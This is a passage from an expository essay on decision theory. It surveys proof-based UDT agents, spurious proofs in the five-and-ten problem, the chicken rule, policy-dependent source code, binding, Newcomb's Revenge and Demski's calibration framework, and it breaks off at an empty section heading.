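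There is no proof that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If PA could prove that the agent does not two-box, it could also prove that two-boxing implies any outcome, including this one. The agent would find that proof in the first round and take both boxes, so PA would have proved something false. As long as PA proves only truths, it cannot prove that the agent will refuse either option.

We can show that the agent will one-box by assuming that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so the agent cannot reproduce our argument by searching for proofs in PA. The agent can therefore have its complete source code and still treat both actions as open.

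The algorithm needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop, and hence whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, not write practical software. Vladimir Slepnev's earlier version, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, needs no oracle. It checks every proof up to a fixed length, then takes the action with the highest utility it has found. By taking that action, the agent makes the "if" part of the conditional about it true. The conditionals about the other actions have false "if" parts, but the agent uses them only to reject those actions.

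Slepnev's warning against using this method to judge other agents applies to both versions. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where the payoff is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA can prove that this program never outputs Med, so it can also prove that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. A proof-searcher that checks Med before High therefore recommends Med. When the searcher examines itself, it would refute any such proof by acting on it, but it cannot do this for a program that ignores its recommendations.

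### The five-and-ten problem

Small changes to the search can make an agent fail at a much simpler task. Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program returns the value of the bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to some amount x, taking $10 leads to some amount y, and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

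One would expect it to find no such proof, but it does. Let X be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes $10 it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA can prove X.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find the proof, so it takes the $5.
3. The first half of X is then true, because the world pays $5 for taking $5.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
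5. So if PA can prove X, X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, since it only involves what two programs do.
6. Löb's theorem states that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then PA can prove P.
7. PA can therefore prove X, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem allows the argument to assume in step 1 what it concludes in step 7, even though this looks circular. PA can prove that a statement is true if provable only if it can prove the statement itself. Here PA can prove the conditional because the agent acts on the proofs it finds, and its action makes X true. Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, because the proof is valid.

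Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the failure to the agent's knowledge of how it searches for proofs. Step 2 is easy here because the agent acts on any proof that favours $5. For an agent that uses the first payoff it can prove for each action, step 2 also requires showing that the agent would prove "taking $10 leads to $0" before "taking $10 leads to $10". This is not always possible. If it were, a similar argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

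A fairer agent might accept the first proof it finds about the payoffs of both actions and choose accordingly. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the world program. But if the payoff for $10 depends on a complicated calculation, the true proof gets longer. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) points out that a spurious proof can skip that calculation, so it may be shorter than the true one. If the calculation returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent could make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

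UDT1 can choose badly even when its "mathematical intuition" subroutine is truthful. A commenter under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the subroutine is 99 percent confident that action 1 leads to 1 and that action 2 leads to 5. The agent then takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are true, the first only because the agent never takes action 1.

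An agent with some uncertainty about its own behaviour avoids the division by zero, but its estimates can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it considers only cases in which it is malfunctioning. If it goes left for that reason, it is making a mistake. An agent can learn more realistic expectations by occasionally taking each action at random, provided it plays similar games often enough.

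### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev and Nesov's repair makes the agent contradict any proof that rules out one of its actions. The algorithm in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) has three steps:

1. If the formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility that the system proves would follow from it.
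3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove from the world program alone that taking $10 leads to $10. If PA could also prove that taking $10 leads to $0, the two results together would prove that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take it under the chicken rule, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

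Benson-Tilsen shows that something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for a class of simple agents. These agents have a halting oracle, know the order in which they check possible payoffs, and keep the first payoff they can prove for each action. If PA rules an action out, every payoff is provable for it, so the agent records whichever it checks first. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that checks $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill takes the $5. If it checked the highest conceivable payoff first for both, it would take the $10, because any action it had ruled out would then appear to have the highest payoff, and the agent would take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that checking the highest payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best result without knowing the true payoffs. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts from the best outcome, so it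 has the chicken rule built in.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious equivalent is to take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal.

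Slepnev's algorithm also requires the formal system to prove some payoff for each action. A reader suggested assigning a payoff of zero to any action for which it can't. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but did not want to call the result optimal, because such cases often arise in games between players with different payoffs, and he had no good solution for those games.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises a different problem, using an agent that always pictures a number just before selecting it and at no other time. Anyone with a scan of the agent's brain could show that it will take the $5. The chicken rule applies only if the agent can turn this evidence into a proof in its own formal system.

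*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a more damaging example. Action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so leads to 10. Assuming that PA is consistent, action 1 looks like the right choice, but PA can prove that taking it leads to 0. If the agent takes action 1, it has found a proof that action 1 leads to 10. PA can then prove both that the agent takes action 1 and that it gets 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. Only an inconsistent PA can prove its own consistency, so the agent gets 0.

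The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Adding the chicken rule does not help, because within PA the agent can then take action 1 only if the rule is triggered, which again requires PA to be inconsistent.

The consistency example suggests that even a natural-looking proof can give the wrong answer about an action the agent does not take. Its proof that action 1 leads to 0 doesn't start by proving that the agent avoids action 1. This matters for attempts to identify spurious conditionals by their proofs. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested dismissing a conditional if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its "if" part. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer.

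### The same code or different code

All these methods keep the agent's code fixed and suppose that it returns something it does not, which is mathematically false. Schwarz questions this setup and suggests that an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible because such agents could exist.

Jessica Taylor (2020) develops a similar idea in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. A robot learns that its source code is A. It then takes action X, believing it could have taken Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X, as it must. If it still believes it could have taken Y, it seems committed to a world in which A returns Y, which is incoherent.

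Under counterfactual nonrealism, one of Taylor's alternatives, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken Y. While deciding, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 10". Once it knows that it took X, every conditional about taking Y is trivially true and therefore useless. Proof-searching agents work roughly like this.

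Taylor sees two problems with nonrealism. Spurious proofs remain possible, and whether an option was open depends on who is asking. A more powerful computer might know that the robot would take X, in which case the computer could not assess the robot's alternatives the way the robot does.

Taylor therefore prefers the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y after seeing code A, its policy would have been different. A program can have only one policy, so the robot's code would also have been different, perhaps B, and it would have seen B instead. What the robot sees thus depends on its whole policy, including what it would do later. Taylor accepts this departure from the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions, and regards UDT as the natural decision theory for policy-dependent source code.

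In Newcomb's problem, this gives a different result from installing new code at noon. If the agent had two-boxed, it would have had different code all along, so Omega would have scanned that code at 11 am and left the box empty. The agent can therefore favour one-boxing without supposing that any program returns an impossible output.

Taylor also thinks the approach makes the chicken rule unnecessary. A spurious proof starts by showing that code A outputs $5. But if the agent's code would have been different in the case where it took the $10, that proof doesn't show what would have happened in that case.

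In the discussion of Taylor's essay, Abram Demski objected that this only pushes the difficulty further back. If the code had been B, the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to write it. Taylor accepts that the supposition changes the past. Traced back far enough, the changes lead to different initial conditions, random events or laws of physics, or to the agent being somewhere else in the world. Such a world would be strange but not necessarily contradictory.

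Demski's more serious concern was that strange worlds make poor guides to action. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left always gives a reward of 10. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine a world whose programmers gave it code that goes right despite everything it has learned. Such code might contain an exception that makes it go right on at least one turn in ten. If some of the worlds with exceptions have very large rewards, going right will look attractive because it would mean the agent is in one of them. The agent might then never learn to go left more than about 90 percent of the time. Demski said he was guessing how such an agent would reason.

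Taylor compared this to the smoking lesion, where abstaining is only a sign of good health. Taylor agreed that policy-dependent source code would have a lot in common with EDT, but thought it even stranger to suppose that a perfect optimiser returns the worse action. After the exchange, Demski found the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail in cases like his.

Another reader suggested keeping the imagined change as small as possible by replacing A with A′, which is identical except that it returns Y in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world familiar, and Taylor accepted it as one form of policy-dependent source code. But it requires deciding where to make the change. As in Nesov's example, the agent should take both boxes if only its own code changes, and one box if Omega's copy changes too.

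### Whether an earlier choice avoids the problem

The preprocessing account seems to avoid counterpossibles, because the program that runs at noon compares possible replacements for itself. Neither a one-boxing program nor a two-boxing program is contradictory, and running each one shows what it would do. Benson-Tilsen makes a similar observation about proof search. If the world responds only to an agent's behaviour, one can evaluate the agent's options correctly by putting other programs in its place, without supposing that the original does something it doesn't do.

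However, the regress objection applies here too. If the noon program is going to install one-boxing, "the noon program installs two-boxing" is itself a counterpossible. The noon program can also act on a spurious proof. If it searches for proofs in the same way, every step of the five-and-ten argument still holds when "takes $5" is replaced with "installs a program that takes $5", and likewise for $10. The noon program therefore installs the program that takes the $5.

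The noon program could avoid this by testing each candidate in the world program and installing the one with the highest payoff, without proving anything about its own choice. But a program can also test its options this way at 2 pm. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed that the agent run the world with its output set to 1, then to 2, and so on, and return the best output. Slepnev replied that the agent may not be able to identify where its output enters the world program, as in Nesov's example.

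Choosing in advance does not remove that obstacle, because the program that makes the advance choice faces it too. In one example, a predictor scans the program at 11 am and the program rewrites itself at noon. If the program holds the scan fixed while comparing candidate rewrites, it installs two-boxing, as the CDT agent did. If it lets the scan vary with each candidate, it is already supposing that its own fixed code leads to a different choice from the one it actually makes. Preprocessing helps only when nothing before the rewrite depends on the result, and even then the program has to avoid drawing spurious conclusions about itself.

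### Predicting one's own choice

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether someone can deliberate about an act she can already predict. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a real decision, a controversy Gallow notes in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*. He thought the agent has so much evidence linking her act to the prediction that she cannot regard her choice as the cause of what happens, and so cannot see herself as choosing freely.

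James Joyce replied in *Are Newcomb Problems Really Decisions?* (2007) that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do differ from her other beliefs because they are closely tied to the causes of the act. As she makes up her mind, she creates new evidence about what she will do, and this evidence can outweigh the correlations she already knew about. So she can know that people like her usually take one box and still regard taking both as up to her.

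Under CDT, an agent who predicts her own act can still compare her options. Gallow describes a game show with a possible $1,000,000 behind one door, a certain $10,000 behind another, and predictions that are 51 percent reliable. If b is the contestant's probability of opening both doors, the expected value under CDT is $510,000 − $20,000b for opening one door and $520,000 − $20,000b for opening both. Even a contestant who is certain that she will open both can compare $490,000 for opening one with $500,000 for opening both, and the difference is $10,000 whatever she expects to do.

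In other cases, predicting that you will take an action gives you a reason not to take it. Gallow adapts a story in which Death has predicted where you will go and waits in either Aleppo or Damascus. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If you go to Aleppo, Death is there with probability 60 percent. If you go to Damascus, Death is there with probability 90 percent. If a is your probability of going to Aleppo, CDT values Aleppo at 9 − 5a and Damascus at 1 + 5a. It recommends Aleppo when a is below 0.8 and Damascus when a is above 0.8, so its advice changes as you become convinced that you will follow it.

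Self-prediction can also alter what EDT recommends. Some of its defenders argue that a contestant who notices herself leaning toward opening both doors has already learned what the producers probably predicted. Her final act then gives her no more information about the money, so EDT recommends opening both. Gallow objects that she may not know her own leanings or how they will determine her choice, and that she may choose without reflecting at all.

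An EDT agent that is certain of its act has to divide by zero when it considers the alternative. In the discussion of Taylor's essay, Demski suggests treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from unconditional ones. An agent could then have a sensible expectation about taking the $10 even if it were sure that it would take the $5. Demski claims that such an agent could avoid the five-and-ten problem, although this depends on its conditional probabilities being sensible to begin with.

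Joyce's agent and the agent that takes the $5 both have beliefs about their acts that they make true by acting. But Joyce's agent compares the options, decides to take both boxes, and therefore believes that she will. The other agent rejects the $10 because of a proof that is valid only because the agent rejects the $10.

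## Whether following the best policy still counts as deciding

An updateless program can compare its options at 2 pm and, as a result, take only the opaque box. It does so because one-boxing is part of the best policy, even though taking the other box too would add $1,000 to whatever the opaque box holds. One might object that such an agent is obeying a policy and no longer deciding anything. This is plainly true of some agents described in the philosophical literature on binding.

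### Binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces and offering them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. Eve may eat whatever she takes, but she is expelled from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10.

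Suppose Eve is sure that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. If she is going to take infinitely many others, refusing this one won't prevent the loss of 10. If she isn't, taking it won't cause that loss. So she takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have given her 0.

Planning at the start to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because when Satan offers the next one, she has the same reason to take it as before. She needs to be able to bind herself so that she cannot reconsider. Arntzenius and colleagues say that once she has bound herself to a plan, she has no future decisions. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If she still had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would take infinitely many with probability 1.

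Arntzenius and colleagues say that rational people should welcome this ability, but that lacking it is not a defect of rationality. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), attributes to them the stronger view that ideally rational agents need it, and has some sympathy with that view.

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he noticed that few one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Many agreed that their argument would also support one-boxing if both boxes were transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They thought that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will supply the million. Schwarz accepts that you should commit before the prediction if you can. But he thinks your later self would then be an automaton that takes one box without deciding to. A rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, although in his view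 nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

By definition, a bound agent decides nothing. The claim that nobody can rationally decide to one-box is the causal theorist's usual verdict on that act. It does not follow from anything about binding, and it applies only to agents who do decide.

Meacham distinguishes two ways to understand binding. The first gives the agent extra acts, so that at every decision she can pick a complete strategy and go straight to the outcome that following it would have produced. The second treats binding as willpower, so that she still faces each later decision but always does what she planned. He argues that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean the extra acts, because willpower gives a CDT agent no advantage. If her plan agrees with CDT at every step, she would have acted that way without willpower. If it disagrees, she stops being a CDT agent when she carries it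 out.

If Eve skips to the end, she makes no later choice that could violate CDT, whereas refusing the million-and-first piece by willpower is a choice that violates it.

### Resolute choice and cohesive theory

Edward McClennen defended something close to the willpower version in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it later, even when she would otherwise prefer something else. She is free to abandon the plan, but she treats having adopted it as a reason to continue.

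Someone who resolved to one-box before the prediction would therefore take one box, knowing she could have another $1,000 by taking both. She still deliberates a little when she acts, since she has to recognise that this is the situation she planned for. She follows the plan intentionally but does not rank the options again. That seems enough to call it a decision, though she did most of the comparing earlier. The theory offers less to someone who first hears of Newcomb's problem when the boxes are already in front of her, since she has no earlier resolution to keep.

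Cohesive expected utility theory, which Meacham considers in his 2010 paper, doesn't require an earlier resolution. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. According to the theory, the agent should find the strategy that is best given her initial beliefs and perform the act it assigns to her present problem. Schwarz places the theory in a family with Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and with functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's close relative of UDT. He says that agents who follow these theories choose deliberately rather than blindly, by asking which acts the agents who do well are disposed to perform. The later self deliberates, and may be considering the problem for the first time.

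A UDT agent that works out its policy when it is asked to act belongs with these agents. Schwarz's bound agent no longer decides based on its own information and goals. The UDT agent still compares policies by its own goals when it acts, but its use of information is less straightforward because it sets its observation aside when ranking them.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem this hardly matters, because the agent sees nothing that reveals what is in the opaque box. In counterfactual mugging it matters a great deal, because the agent knows that the coin has landed on the losing side and pays anyway. An agent can set a fact aside and still be able to reconsider, just as a judge who disregards inadmissible evidence still reaches a verdict. This is a reply to anyone who says that such an agent isn't really deciding from its information.

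Eve's case shows how the two differ. If she stops after n pieces she gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so one more piece is always better and no policy is best. For cases like this, Meacham lets an agent choose any option that comes close enough to the upper limit. Suppose an updateless Eve looks for the policy that takes the fewest pieces while getting within a thousandth of the limit. Since 1/2¹⁰ is 1/1,024, she stops after ten. She can always reconsider, and even if she forgot this result after each offer, she would work it out again at the eleventh piece and refuse for the same reason. An Eve who could only look up "refuse" in a stored table would be bound, even if she had used UDT to write the table.

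### Newcomb's Revenge

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, you learn about the prediction only after the predictor has made it. Spohn still recommends that we all bind ourselves to one-boxing, in case we ever meet such a predictor. The obvious argument for this is that one-boxers and two-boxers fare differently only in Newcomb problems, where one-boxers tend to get richer.

Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There is again a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take the opaque box or both. This time a demon has tried to work out what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She leaves the opaque box empty if you would one-box there, and puts a million in it if you would two-box there. If the predictions are correct, the winnings are as follows:

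| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

A commenter under Schwarz's post asked whether a follower of FDT would bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's problem and two-box in the Revenge. She would, and the table already assumes that everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge. But this policy doesn't get her the million in the Revenge, because the demon filled the opaque box according to what she would do in Newcomb's problem.

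Let q be the probability that you will face the Revenge and 1 − q the probability that you will face Newcomb's problem. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is the better disposition if

(1 − q) × 999,000 > q × 1,000,000,

which means that q must be below about 0.49975. If the two problems are equally likely, two-boxers come out $500 ahead on average. Schwarz considers neither problem more far-fetched than the other, so he thinks we cannot say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

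Defenders of FDT might call the Revenge unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their theory is superior in problems where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and the Revenge is not one of these. Schwarz sees no relevant difference, since each demon gives a million to people she believes have a certain disposition. But in Newcomb's problem the demon rewards the act that the agent is about to perform, while in the Revenge the demon was not predicting anything the agent does with the boxes.

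But a defender of UDT cannot dismiss the Revenge on these grounds, because UDT is meant for problems in which payoffs depend on how the agent would respond to inputs it does not receive. The Revenge also satisfies the policy fairness assumption of *Understanding Trust*, because the payoff depends only on outward behaviour across both problems. A UDT agent whose prior made the Revenge more likely than Newcomb's problem would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. As with No-mega and counterfactual mugging, the best policy depends on which beings the agent expects to meet. The Revenge therefore refutes the claim that one-boxers do better whatever the world is like, but it does not undermine the practice of ranking policies.

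Another commenter, citing a 2014 essay by Soares, argued that we play Newcomb-like games constantly but seldom meet revengeful demons. People decide whether to trust us with power or money by judging our character. Someone who can be relied on not to abuse that trust passes up a small gain and gets a much larger one, as a one-boxer does. A reply under the post pointed out that this assumes people care only about money, pleasure or years in prison. People also care about integrity, their reputation and the other person, so many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem may not be.

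Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), had already developed this point with a prisoner's dilemma between Twinky and her clone. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But suppose Twinky minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve a total of 2 years if Twinky stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. Staying silent is never worse, so a caring CDT agent can cooperate without any new decision theory.

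He concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT. But he distinguishes which agent an engineer should build from what it is rational to choose. He thinks you should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 if it will save you from ruin and you'll never be in this position again, because you are already being blackmailed, even if blackmailers avoid people who refuse.

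### Acts and policies as separate questions

That distinction might end the dispute. Perhaps CDT and EDT are theories of which act is best, UDT is a theory of which policy is best, and both kinds of theory can be right. MacAskill (2019) proposes something like this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, after criticizing FDT as a theory of acts.

MacAskill's main example has two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because a simulation of you chose Right. She would have left the box empty if the simulation had chosen Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to your choice. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, even though you can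 see that taking it will kill you.

As a policy, Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ probability of a horrible death and otherwise costs nothing, while Right costs $100. Left is the better policy if avoiding that death is worth less than 10²⁶ dollars to you. But as an act, Left is dreadful for someone looking at the bomb. MacAskill thinks choosing Left then violates one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, that someone certain of each option's outcome should take the one with the highest payoff.

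He takes CDT and EDT to be standards for judging acts, and he suspects that FDT's defenders are answering a different question, about which procedure would earn an agent the most. A standard for judging acts need not be the procedure that an agent should use to choose them. In chess, for example, checkmate is the standard for winning, but players need other rules to guide their moves, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

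MacAskill's alternative is a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and anything else by expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can imply that defecting is the right act but that a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be. Being cooperative might benefit you because you will play again, or because other people can tell what you're like. The view is modelled on global consequentialism in ethics, which judges motives and decision procedures, as well as acts, by their consequences. One argument for global consequentialism is that act consequentialism doesn't address what kind of person to be, but Thornley rejects this argument.

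Global CDT still differs from UDT about policies, because it counts only what becoming a certain sort of person would cause. If Omega has already scanned the agent, global CDT recommends being a two-boxer for this problem, like the CDT agent that rewrites its code too late, while UDT recommends the one-boxing policy. The two theories therefore differ in more than whether each evaluates acts or policies.

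According to Abram Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a version that avoids this difficulty, in which UDT applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts. A betting case from Frank Arntzenius, which Meacham retells, shows how much difference this can make. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

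An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whether she is told that she will win her bet or lose it, because winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Over ten games, she can expect one win and nine losses, for a total of −$7. If she applied the same standard to policies before hearing anything, she would bet on the Yankees every time and expect to gain $7.

MacAskill objects to judging choices from the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. He thinks you would still order avocado if you maximised expected utility according to the prior. Demski answered in the comments that a policy can respond to what you learn. Even judged from the prior, "order whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "order avocado", so an updateless agent orders hummus.

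### Transparent boxes

The dispute over acts and policies is sharpest when both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent sees the contents, then decides whether to take both boxes or only the large one. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, whatever the large box holds, because the agent can see that the small one adds $1,000.

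A policy has to specify what the agent does when the large box is full and what it does when the large box is empty, so there are four policies. What they earn depends on which of these responses Omega examines. Omega might consider only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and fill it if the agent would then leave the small box. Or it might consider only what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, and fill it if the agent would leave the small box in that case. With perfect predictions, the policies earn these amounts:

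| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Omega examines the full case | Omega examines the empty case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the small box | Leave the small box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take the small box | Take the small box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

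If Omega examines the empty case, the best policy is to leave the small box when the large one is empty and take both when it is full. An agent with this policy would leave with nothing if the large box were empty. But Omega knows this and fills the large box, so the agent never has to leave with nothing and collects the contents of both boxes.

If Omega examines the case where the large box is full, the agent has to leave the small box in that case. Its response to an empty box has no influence on whether Omega fills the large one, so always leaving the small box ties with taking it only when the large one is empty. The tie disappears if Omega sometimes leaves the large box empty by mistake. If this happens 1 percent of the time, the first policy averages $990,000 and the second averages $990,010.

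The problem has to specify which hypothetical Omega examines, because "predict what the agent will do" can be impossible to satisfy. An agent that takes both boxes when the large one is full and only one when it is empty would make every such prediction false. Meacham, following Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of the case, bars such agents from playing. If Omega examines only what an agent would do when the large box is empty, these agents earn the most.

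Demski uses transparent boxes in *Coherent Care*, an essay arguing that UDT and its rivals are not merely answering different questions. In his version, Omega examines only what the agent would do on seeing that the large box is full. Demski writes that it is better to be an agent who would leave the small box even when the large one is empty. One reader objected that an agent who sees an empty large box should obviously take the small one, since Omega never asked about that situation. The reader is right about the rule as Demski states it, though Demski's claim would be correct if Omega examined the empty case instead. His wider argument doesn't depend on the mistake, because under either rule an agent that always takes the small box gets only $1,000, while the best policy gets at least $1,000,000.

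MacAskill's bomb has a similar ambiguity. A commenter asked what the simulation saw in the Left box. If it saw no bomb, it would have chosen Left and saved $100, so the predictor should have left the box empty. An agent who does see a bomb must then be facing one of the predictor's extremely rare errors. Its response affects only its own survival, and under UDT it should take Right. UDT recommends Left only if the simulation also sees the bomb.

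### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski traces the "different questions" view to an assumption about what decision theory is for. On what he calls the advice stance, someone faces a choice and the theorist says what to do. On the design stance, the theorist builds an agent and sees how well it performs. He defines three terms to separate them:

- A decision-point is a subjective state together with a set of available actions. The subjective state contains the agent's probabilities and utilities, and for CDT also some causal information.
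- A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an action.
- A decision problem is a function, possibly a random one, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a record of what happened.

An adviser needs only a decision-point, such as "you see a full box and may take the small one too", but a decision problem must also specify how an agent would get there. The problem can call the agent's decision procedure on several decision-points and use the answers, as Omega does when it considers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, but it cannot read the procedure's source code. A stored table and a program that computes each answer therefore count as the same procedure if their outputs match. Demski's test can show that one procedure earns more than another, but not whether either deliberates.

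The definition makes it possible to ask whether an agent fits a problem at all. Suppose that in the smoking lesion problem, half the population has the lesion, including 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers. CDT agents smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so only half of the CDT agents who smoke will have it. If a CDT agent is told that smokers like itself have an 80 percent chance of having the lesion, the description is false. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a procedure by how it handles beliefs that the problem itself makes false. He calls beliefs calibrated when they match what happens, and offers two ways to make this precise.

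Under observation calibration, each call to the procedure comes with an observation o, and the agent acts on that observation without remembering earlier ones. Let P be the true distribution over worlds when this procedure is put into the problem. The probability that the agent assigns to each world w must then equal

P(w | o),

and its utility estimates must be accurate in the same way. The requirement lapses if P(o) is zero. Omega may therefore ask what an agent would do on seeing a full box even if that agent never really sees one. Transparent Newcomb passes this test for every procedure, while the smoking lesion fails it for CDT.

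Under subjective-state calibration, the observation is the agent's entire subjective state. The probabilities in that state must match how often each outcome occurs in runs of the problem where the state appears anywhere, including inside Omega's imagination. Omega can no longer call the procedure on a state in which the agent is certain the large box is full when it is really empty. The agent can know only that the box appears full. An agent that would take the small box never meets a full box outside Omega's imagination, so its calibrated probability that the box is really full is zero. This condition suits agents that update, because it gives them the information they need to account for the possibility that they are imaginary, much as Cooper and colleagues' CDT agent accounts for the possibility that it is a simulation.

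Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he says he could be persuaded that the two conditions are equally general. If we accept observation calibration and judge every procedure by its average performance, CDT, EDT and UDT are all answers to the same question. UDT earns the most in transparent Newcomb and in counterfactual mugging. But it needs a prior, which the problem does not supply, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the decision-point alone.

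Someone who takes the advice stance can reject this test. David Lewis argued that decision theory should also say what is rational for partly rational agents, including those who lack self-knowledge, so he would not discard a problem just because its description is false of a fully rational agent. One of Demski's readers had the opposite intuition about the two examples. The reader found transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor incoherent, but thought the smoking lesion was fairly well defined because a partial correlation leaves room to resist the urge to smoke. A defender of CDT can agree that UDT agents earn more on average but deny that this settles what someone looking at a full box should do.

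Demski has another argument for this opponent, based on agents in nature. An animal's parts and actions mostly serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide, for example, and a heart pumps blood. He thinks that good advice should likewise not set an agent's decisions against one another. Telling an agent to take the small box whenever the large one is full does this, because it gains $1,000 at that decision-point and costs the agent $999,000 overall. One test he suggests is Pareto-optimality, which a procedure fails if some other procedure would be better judged from at least one decision-point and worse judged from none.

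The argument requires the agent to want the same thing at every decision-point, and Demski allows that it may not. An agent might care only about what happens in the real world and treat the result of Omega's coin toss as part of finding out what it cares about. Once it learns that it lost the toss, it has no interest in the $10,000 it would have received otherwise, and Demski accepts that it may refuse to pay. He adds that he has not fully worked this idea out. For such an agent, the best policy and the best act are answers to different questions, because when it meets Omega it no longer wants what the policy was designed to get.

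## Agents with limited computation, and how early to fix a policy

UDT1.1 gives the same output whether it ranks its policies at noon or at 2 pm, but only if it can finish the calculation. An agent with limited time has to act on what it has worked out so far. The longer it thinks, the more it may learn about what a predictor has already done, and learning this can leave it poorer, so it has a reason to fix its policy early, even if it never rewrites its code.

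### When the agent can compute the prediction

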